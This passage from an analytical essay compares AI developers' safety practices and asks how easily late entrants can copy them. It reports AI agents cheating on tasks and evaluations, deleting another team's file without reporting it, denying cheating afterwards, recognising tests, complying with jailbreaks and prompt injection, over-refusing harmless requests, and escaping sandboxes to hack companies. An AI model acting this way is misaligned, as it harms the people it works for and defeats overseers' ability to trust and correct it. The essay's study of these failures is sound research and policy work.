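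A follower who reads this can skip the 85 million tokens and the failed attempts before them. Kutasov and colleagues list the steps for making the data and print the instructions they tested for the earlier transcripts. At Claude Sonnet 4's list price of $15 per million output tokens, 3 million tokens cost $45. Drafts and rewrites would multiply that several times, but it would still be trivial for anyone who can afford to train a large model.

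In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of training on such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which would matter to a follower that planned much more training. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment was meant to make the model harmless, so the result is weak evidence that the benefits would last through months of training on coding problems.

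Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers' base models may respond differently, and that details they did not document may matter. Some of those details are tacit knowledge, which a follower cannot get from a written account.

### When AI agents do the research

If a borrowed method works poorly on a follower's model, the follower might be able to search for a better one cheaply. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do this search. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

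For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and received scores from a separate evaluator. It could see what the other four had tried. The agents were not allowed to use test questions, or training data from any stronger model, and a method didn't count if it significantly reduced the model's general ability.

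Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If b is the original score, s the new score and 1 a perfect score, this share is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of its results on several tests, so it scored zero if any one of them showed no improvement. The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82 percent for deception and 26 percent for sycophancy. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of many attempts. But for all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

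For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

The search cost an estimated $1,400 per failure before scoring. Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, and around 160 half-hour training runs would add about $400 at $5 per chip-hour. This estimate may be too low, since Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports an average of $22 per agent-hour, training included, for an earlier experiment. At that rate the search would cost about $5,300, still less than a week's work by one researcher at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

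The code and tests for the search are public, so a follower could run it on its own model. It would need access to an agent about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, which a late entrant near the compute cap might have built itself. It might not need a better model to imitate, because 74 percent of the agents' methods used answers written by the small model they were trying to repair.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72 percent. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, whereas Tülu 3 used hundreds of thousands of comparisons. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten failures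 that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

### Testing against the price of a training run

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models, METR at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research at about $15 million. A large developer with higher salaries might spend $25 million. GPT-6, then unreleased, seemed likely to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies suggested about 1 percent, to allow for staff, complexity and delay.

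These are rough guesses, and they describe a leader with a very large training budget. A good set of tests doesn't cost much less when the model is cheaper to train. Testing at $25 million would equal 9 percent of the $280 million spent on computing for a run at 10^26 FLOP. At a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the run would cost only $2.8 million, and testing would cost nine times as much as training. A low ceiling would therefore let in developers for whom proper testing was by far the largest expense. They could split that expense by sharing a tester, as today's developers partly do with METR and Apollo.

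### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They tested s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of dangerous questions. The model it was built from had done so for only 16.7 percent, so learning to reason had eroded its earlier safety training. Ten minutes of training on 1,000 short refusals cut the rate to 0.8 percent, but the model's average score on mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, which is too large a loss for a commercial model.

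Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training weakened a model's reasoning because other models or people had worded the examples, which pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. They had the model put the examples into its own words before training on them, and this recovered much of the lost reasoning ability.

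| Safety training | Model | Safety score, before and after | Reasoning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusals (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 39.6 → 99.2 | 63.4 → 32.5 |
| Refusals with long reasoning (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 39.6 → 69.2 | 63.4 → 56.3 |
| Curt refusals (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 38.3 → 99.5 | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| The same refusals in the model's own words (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 |
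| STAR-1 examples (Wang and colleagues) | Average of five models | 54.0 → 94.0 | 61.2 → 60.1 |
| STAR-1 examples (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 38.3 → 98.4 | 57.8 → 40.7 |
| AI feedback (Sun and colleagues) | R1-distilled 7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |

The teams used different tests, so only the change within each row is informative. Even so, the two STAR-1 rows count against the view that copying is easy. Training on the same dataset lowered reasoning scores by about one point for its creators and by 17 points for Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues used a different base model and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) five times as high. A follower would need staff who noticed the drop and knew what to change.

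Sun and colleagues try to remove the tax mathematically. At each training step, let g_s be the gradient for safety, which gives the direction of adjustment for that goal, and g_r the gradient for reasoning. If the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the two conflict, and a step towards safety costs some reasoning ability. In that case Sun and colleagues replace g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

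which removes the conflicting part. For small steps, what remains does not harm reasoning. They also mix reasoning problems into the training. Their 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points and their 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.5, though DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. The correction is only part of the reason for this good result, since leaving it out lowered the 7-billion model's mathematics score by 2.5 points and its coding score by 1.2.

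Safety training can also make a model refuse requests needlessly. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Afterwards it refused 48 percent, or 22 percent when Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training data. Adding them also lowered the safety score from 99 to 96. A company that needs customers might well accept a larger drop in safety to avoid annoying them.

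### Whether imitation carries safety along

Late entrants that train on a leader's outputs may not acquire its good behaviour along with its abilities. The five models that Wang and colleagues started from are a partial test, because DeepSeek had made them by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. They gave safe responses 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 84 percent for other versions of the same source models that Alibaba and Meta had trained for safety.

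Sun and colleagues gave the same test to the teacher model, R1, and its student models. R1 answered safely 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, 72 percent for the one with 7 billion and 85 percent for the one with 14 billion. The students were much smaller than R1, which may explain part of the gap, and neither study was designed to separate the two causes.

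The STAR-1 examples are also R1's outputs, but they made the student models much safer because R1 wrote them in reply to harmful requests and was given a safety policy to follow. Imitation seems to pass on whatever the examples contain, so a follower that collected only a leader's answers to coding problems should not expect its model to learn when to refuse. It could also collect refusals, and would need few of them. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, probably because the model already knew which requests were harmful and only had to learn to act on that knowledge.

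### Whether the training generalises

Because the tests are public, a follower in a hurry could train on similar scenarios and get an excellent score. When Kutasov and colleagues first tried this kind of training, it improved scores on those tests but not on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

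The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could improve only what a test measured. The researchers accept that some failures have no test yet, and that others may appear only after days of work, too slowly for an agent to try hundreds of remedies. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. That risk is greatest where people cannot easily judge the answer themselves.

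Checking the agents' work also takes skilled people. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of proposed changes, dense with jargon. Researchers who read them often formed mistaken impressions. A late entrant could easily afford the agents but might have no one who could tell whether they had solved the problem.

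### What survives once the weights are public

Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, including any safety training its developer copied. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods applied after the main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Their own models, trained on filtered data, withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that filtering does better because a model acquires most of its core knowledge in the main training run, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

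In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that ten thousand fine-tuning steps would take about ten hours on one H200 chip and cost $50. This assumes that the attacker already has the right text and knows how to fine-tune a model. They ran a similar test on models that learn patterns in proteins, removing viral proteins from the training data and then measuring how much retraining would restore the lost ability. Retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing.

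The cost of undoing the filter rises with the size of the model. Restoring the protein model took up to 0.4 percent of the computation used to train it, and the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about 0.05 percent of that model's training text. If the same shares applied to a $280 million run at a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, undoing the filter would cost between about $150,000 and $1.2 million. Nobody has tested this on a model that large. A price in that range would stop most individuals, but not a state or a well-funded group.

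Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also adjusted the model at intervals during training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone.

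Filtering has another weakness, which retraining costs don't measure. The model can still use the missing information if a user supplies it, for instance through a search tool. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but, for this reason, advises developers not to rely on it alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

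### What leaders keep back

Some parts of a safety method are dangerous to publish. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using a collection of more than 24,000 biology papers that its owners release only to approved researchers. A detailed account of the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would also help attackers. Incumbents might share such material with a firm they trusted, but a new state programme might have to do without it.

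Commercial secrecy has been easier to get around. OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through written safety policies before it answers, but kept its data private. Wang and colleagues wrote their own policies, generated their own examples and built a working version for small models, although they could not show that it matched the original.

Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, the developers or users responsible had not applied methods that were already available. Casper and Mindermann conclude that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

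## How large the gap is today and whether it follows date of entry

Published methods help only if developers use them. Today's followers give some idea of how careful late entrants are when no treaty requires it. They trail the incumbents on most measures of safety. The gap is wide in what companies publish and more uneven in how their models behave, and a company's age explains little of it.

### Grades for nine companies

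The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

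An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds about a third of a point and a minus subtracts the same. The winter scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover Mistral. The index lists Zhipu AI under its newer name, Z.ai.

| Company | Founded | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
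|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 (AI laboratory 2013) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | 2019 | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | 2023 | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
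| Mistral | 2023 | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

All three incumbents scored higher than all six followers. The incumbents averaged 2.32 and the followers 0.75, a difference of about one and a half letter grades. None of the nine got more than a C+. Reviewers graded against absolute standards rather than on a curve, so the grading method didn't require any of them to fail.

The gap also seems to have grown. The five followers that appear in both editions fell from an average of 1.08 to 0.84, while the incumbents slipped only from 2.35 to 2.32. Most of the followers' fall comes from xAI and DeepSeek, which each lost more than half a point. But the two editions are not strictly comparable, because the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven and the institute added indicators for military work and for the handling of major incidents. The letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI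 dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, because a C+ starts at 2.3.

### Why a company's age explains little

The three companies with an F all started in 2023. If grades were unrelated to age, the three youngest of the nine companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the last three places. That looks like good evidence that newcomers are careless.

The link between late entry and low scores is weaker than it looks, because it disappears when the three companies from 2023 are left out. Across all nine companies, counting Meta from the start of its AI laboratory in 2013, the rank correlation between being young and scoring badly is 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few companies, chance produces a figure like that fairly often. Among the other six, the correlation is −0.6, which means that younger companies tended to score better. Anthropic, the youngest of the six,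 came first, and Alibaba Cloud, the oldest if Meta is counted from 2013, came last.

Age also cannot explain why, in half a year, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. xAI stopped answering the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Decisions by a few executives seem to have mattered more than either company's age.

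For a compute cap, the more relevant date is when a company reaches the frontier. Alibaba Cloud, for example, is older than any of the incumbents but is still a follower. The three companies at the frontier took the first three places, and the odds against that happening by chance are again about 84 to 1. This does not show that arriving late makes a company careless, because companies at the frontier also have more money to spend on safety staff and face more pressure from journalists and governments. Publishing safety research also raises a company's score on the index, and large laboratories publish a lot of it.

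Money doesn't fully explain the gap either. Epoch AI's analysis suggested that xAI had plenty of chips, and Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. Yet xAI scored below Zhipu AI, which spends far less on compute than Anthropic does. A treaty drafter could not predict a newcomer's safety practice from its budget or its date of entry.

It may be fairer to compare companies at the same age. Companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI was then almost eight years old, and Google DeepMind older still. xAI published its framework before its third birthday, because it had an example to follow. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, including followers such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. None of the twelve was Chinese, and Mistral was missing too.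 (DeepSeek's policy came out only in December 2026, after its grade.)

By this standard, some followers have been quicker than the incumbents were, but the comparison is less reassuring under a cap. OpenAI had no framework in its early years, when its models couldn't do much harm. A follower that reaches the ceiling in its third year already has a dangerous model, so it has to be careful much earlier in its history than the incumbents did.

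### How much of the gap is disclosure

None of the three companies that received an F answered the survey, and the five that answered ranked in the top five. One explanation is that secretive companies get bad grades whatever they do in private. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Another explanation is that companies with few safety practices to report have little reason to respond.

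Answering the survey doesn't seem to raise a company's grade much. Zhipu AI, which answered, got 0.88, only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The ranking also barely changes without the information-sharing domain, which includes survey response as one of its indicators. If the other five letter grades are converted to numbers and averaged, Alibaba Cloud overtakes Zhipu AI and every other company keeps its place.

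However, the other domains also depend on disclosure. Reviewers cannot credit a company for dangerous-capability tests that it ran but never described. The domains therefore differ mainly in how much of the evidence can come from outside the company.

| Domain | Incumbents' average | Followers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Information sharing | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
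| Governance and accountability | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The gap is smallest in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. All six followers got an F, but the incumbents also did badly, and reviewers found that none had an explicit strategy.

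Outsiders can run most of the safety benchmarks in the current harms category on any model they can use. Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- in that category, a third of a letter grade below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a full letter grade above Meta. In risk assessment, where reviewers look for a company's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the same two companies gave the reviewers almost nothing to assess and got an F.

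This is roughly what we would expect if training methods spread easily and testing does not. A follower can train its model on a thousand published refusals and do well on a public benchmark. Finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon takes staff and time, and publishing the answer attracts few customers. But the two companies would get the same grades if they tested thoroughly in private, so the grades don't establish that they test less.

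A count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, suggests that leading Chinese companies disclose little about the safety of their models. Of 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, SemiAnalysis found a safety result for 31, and only nine of those models had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays these figures from Reuters.

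The nine companies average about 95 models each, so many of the 857 must be minor releases or variants that few people would bother to test separately. SemiAnalysis also covered only Chinese companies, so the count doesn't show how they compare with companies elsewhere. The most worrying finding is that 22 of the 31 results appeared after launch, when it is too late to hold back an open-weight model.

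Chinese companies have some excuse for publishing less. The institute notes that they work under binding rules and draft standards, so they may see less need to publish the voluntary commitments common among American companies. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to reduce the resulting bias in grading. Even so, reviewers attributed the grades of Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own decisions. One reviewer called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

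The institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This probably lowers every company's grades. It could also widen the gap, because Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk in terms familiar to such reviewers, while Mistral's leaders tend to dismiss the risk.

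Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, since their customers add the safety controls they need. There is something in this. One indicator asks whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. But it is only one of 37 indicators, and Zhipu AI, which also publishes weights, scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Publishing weights did not prevent Mistral from writing a safety framework, and its weak results on safety benchmarks concern the model that it shipped. (Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, where AI law is comparatively strict.)

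### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because a tester doesn't need the developer's cooperation. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios several times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

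| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 percent |
| Four open-weight models | Several, including Zhipu AI and Moonshot | 16.6 to 44.1 percent |
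| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 percent |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, which fits the institute's grades. Google DeepMind's results do not fit them. Although Google DeepMind is an incumbent, its Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than every follower's model in the test, and the difference between it and Gemini 4 Neon is larger than the difference between Neon and Grok. Evidently, one can't infer much about a particular model from the company that made it.

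The best open-weight model also cheated about as often as Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. If the followers' models behave as the incumbents' did one generation ago, the gap may partly be a lag, which a cap would give the followers time to make up. Two figures are weak evidence for this, especially with margins this wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

The earlier example of ten developers assumed that an entrant was three times as risky as an incumbent. Cheating rates are not probabilities of catastrophe, but they have been measured for both groups. The best of the four open-weight models cheated four times as often as Claude Fable 5.2 and about twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The worst cheated 55 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A factor of three therefore seems reasonable, though an entrant could easily be much worse, or no worse than an incumbent's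 weaker models.

Gray Swan also tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. The incumbents rank in a different order on this test, but the followers still trail them. Across 15 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeded was 2.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The worst result, 94.3 percent, belonged to an open-weight model from Nvidia, which is a late entrant to frontier models but can afford any safety team it wants.

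Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which may be relevant when OpenAI's models rank first. However, Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, and it gave Nvidia poor results while working with the company on new benchmarks.

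Government testing has also found a gap. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions diverting them from the user's task. The evaluation is now mostly of historical interest because it predates DeepSeek V4.

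Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the original R1 gave safe answers 95 percent of the time. The two results came from different tests and different versions of the model, but they are compatible, because a model can learn to refuse openly harmful requests and still comply with disguised ones. Followers seem to have learned to refuse open requests first, which is easier and is what public benchmarks mostly measure.

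CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American AI abroad, so a similar test from another organisation would be useful. Since 2025, Concordia AI in Beijing has run a public platform that monitors Chinese and Western models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. If testers in both countries found the same gap, it would be much harder to dismiss as promotion.

### When models recognise a test

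A model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere if it knows it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

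If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety scores are hard to compare over time. Incumbents' models have recognised tests more often than followers' models, so past scores would have overstated the gap between them. As followers' models learn to recognise tests too, their scores would improve even if their behaviour in ordinary use did not, and someone looking only at the scores would conclude that safety practice had spread.

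Incumbents' models also misbehave in tests designed by outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cyber security tasks and watched for actions that broke its rules or went beyond the task. All five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at about one run in eight for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one in thirteen for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The models often failed to admit cheating when the testers asked them afterwards.

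Those rates are well above the 0.8 and 4.1 percent recorded for newer models from the same companies in Gray Swan's test. The companies may have improved their models in the months between, or cyber tasks may prompt more cheating. Either way, a cheating rate is specific to one model and one set of tasks, so it isn't a property of the company.

### The incumbents' own record

Nothing so far implies that the incumbents are safe. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face. Faisal writes that some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have worked in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

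Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British evaluation then found that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. By then, staff at leading developers had resigned in protest at how their companies were handling the risks.

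These incidents and the followers' cleaner record are weak evidence that incumbents are the greater danger. Incumbents probably do have more opportunity to cause trouble, because they run stronger agents in larger numbers. But a company has to notice an incident before anyone can count it, and incumbents watch their agents more closely and face more questions about them. The institute's reviewers had the same difficulty with whistleblowing, and could not agree whether DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Mistral deserved any credit for having no reports of retaliation. Alibaba Cloud did disclose a case of an agent acting without permission, and the reviewers thought the company had handled it properly.

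Incumbents' ordinary practice also has gaps. The institute found that no company had run controlled trials on its current flagship model to measure how much it would help a person cause real harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. This timing would matter a good deal under a cap, because a model can escape or sabotage something while only the developer's staff are using it.

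The most serious charge against the leaders is that they have weakened or dropped their promises to pause if their models approached specified dangers. The institute makes this charge against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all made such a promise in some form. It says that in some cases a pause now depends on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

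Varian's model predicts this kind of retreat. A company that wanted to keep selling models and needed a respectable reason would also point to competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart. In either case, the incumbents' current standard can change, and the gap could close because the leaders get worse.

The leaders have nonetheless stopped work when something went wrong. OpenAI paused its most capable training in September 2026. Anthropic paused the reinforcement learning it considered riskiest and planned to have METR review its incidents, according to *anthropic has some alignment problems*. These pauses were voluntary and slowed the companies in a close race, so they are stronger evidence of safety practice than a policy document is. However, better precautions might have prevented the problems that led to them.

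To pause, a developer has to detect the problem, and someone must have the authority to stop the work. The incumbents' arrangements are imperfect. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not establish who at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI's framework names no one with the authority to decide and sets up no body to advise, audit or oversee the company. The reviewers concluded that xAI's danger thresholds were effectively non-binding.

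## What followers have adopted and what cannot be learned from papers

Today's followers do best on safety where they can train a model with published methods, and worst where safety depends on their own testing and decisions. A theory in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would explain this pattern. Ding studied American efforts to help other countries prevent accidents with their nuclear weapons and keep them out of the wrong hands. He argues that engineers can build a simple safety device once they know roughly what it does. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how people pass on mainly by working together. Engineers from both countries then have to discuss sensitive details, which they will do only if they trust each other.

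### Four attempts to make another country's weapons safer

Much of Ding's evidence concerns the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from firing until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. The locks were simple enough that the idea was most of what Soviet engineers needed, so the two countries' weapons designers did not have to meet.

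By the 1990s the locks were far more complicated. Designers put them deep inside the warhead, and some versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. It was hard to explain how to fit one without discussing how the warhead worked.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety that was "eager to learn". American and Chinese weapons scientists met during the 1990s, but the Clinton administration declined to share the locks used on American weapons, partly for fear of revealing too much about the weapons themselves. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs, and the contacts collapsed.

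Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had a strong motive to help secure those weapons because they worried that terrorists might get one. They supplied equipment for guarding nuclear sites, such as night-vision goggles and detectors, but not locks for the weapons themselves. Some American officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about weapon design, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

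Russia is the case where complex assistance worked. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Over years of joint projects, they came to trust each other enough to work together on protecting warheads and bomb material from accidents and theft.

| Recipient | What the United States could share | Trust between engineers | Outcome |
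|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a simple lock | Little, but little needed | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex locks inside the warhead | Some contact, then accusations of spying | Not shared |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex locks inside the warhead | Little | Not shared |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex protection for warheads and material | Built up over years of joint work | Shared |

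Hostility between governments does not explain these outcomes, because the Soviet Union was America's main enemy when it learned about the locks. The strength of the American motive does not explain them either, because it was probably greatest in Pakistan's case. Pakistan is also the most persuasive case for Ding's theory, because the United States shared simple equipment with it but not the complex locks during the same years.

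With only four cases, two random failures would match the theory's prediction one time in six. Trust is also hard to judge separately from the result, since successful cooperation creates trust as well as depending on it. Russia also differed from China and Pakistan because its designers already knew as much about warheads as the Americans did, so the United States risked less by talking to them. Late entrants to frontier AI are more like China and Pakistan in this respect, because they have more to learn that could also make them stronger rivals.

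Since the transfer failed, Pakistani officials have said that their weapons carry code locks of Pakistan's own design. Outsiders can't check how good the locks are, but a determined follower may be able to work out for itself what others won't teach it, at greater expense and after a longer period of danger.

### What a follower can copy

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of these locks to AI. It argues that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. RAND also warns that technical help with safety might improve China's AI capabilities, so it suggests that governments discuss risk management protocols and incident reporting instead. Ding's reasoning implies that such topics are safe to share because they are simple.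 An incumbent has most reason to withhold the know-how that a follower would find hardest to develop alone.

Training recipes, test software and the text of a safety framework are among the simpler things to adopt. Anyone can download the refusal examples of Wang and colleagues or the UK AI Security Institute's test software. A framework is even easier to copy. One text published by METR (2025) has headings for safety mitigations, monitoring after release and incident response, along with "Qualified model evaluation teams" and "Adequate model evaluation resources". A follower could adapt the document in an afternoon but might need years to find a qualified team.

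Four parts of safety practice probably depend more on experience.

- **Drawing out a model's full abilities.** A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because it refused, or because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. Testers have to read the records of its work and try again before they can conclude that it is incapable.
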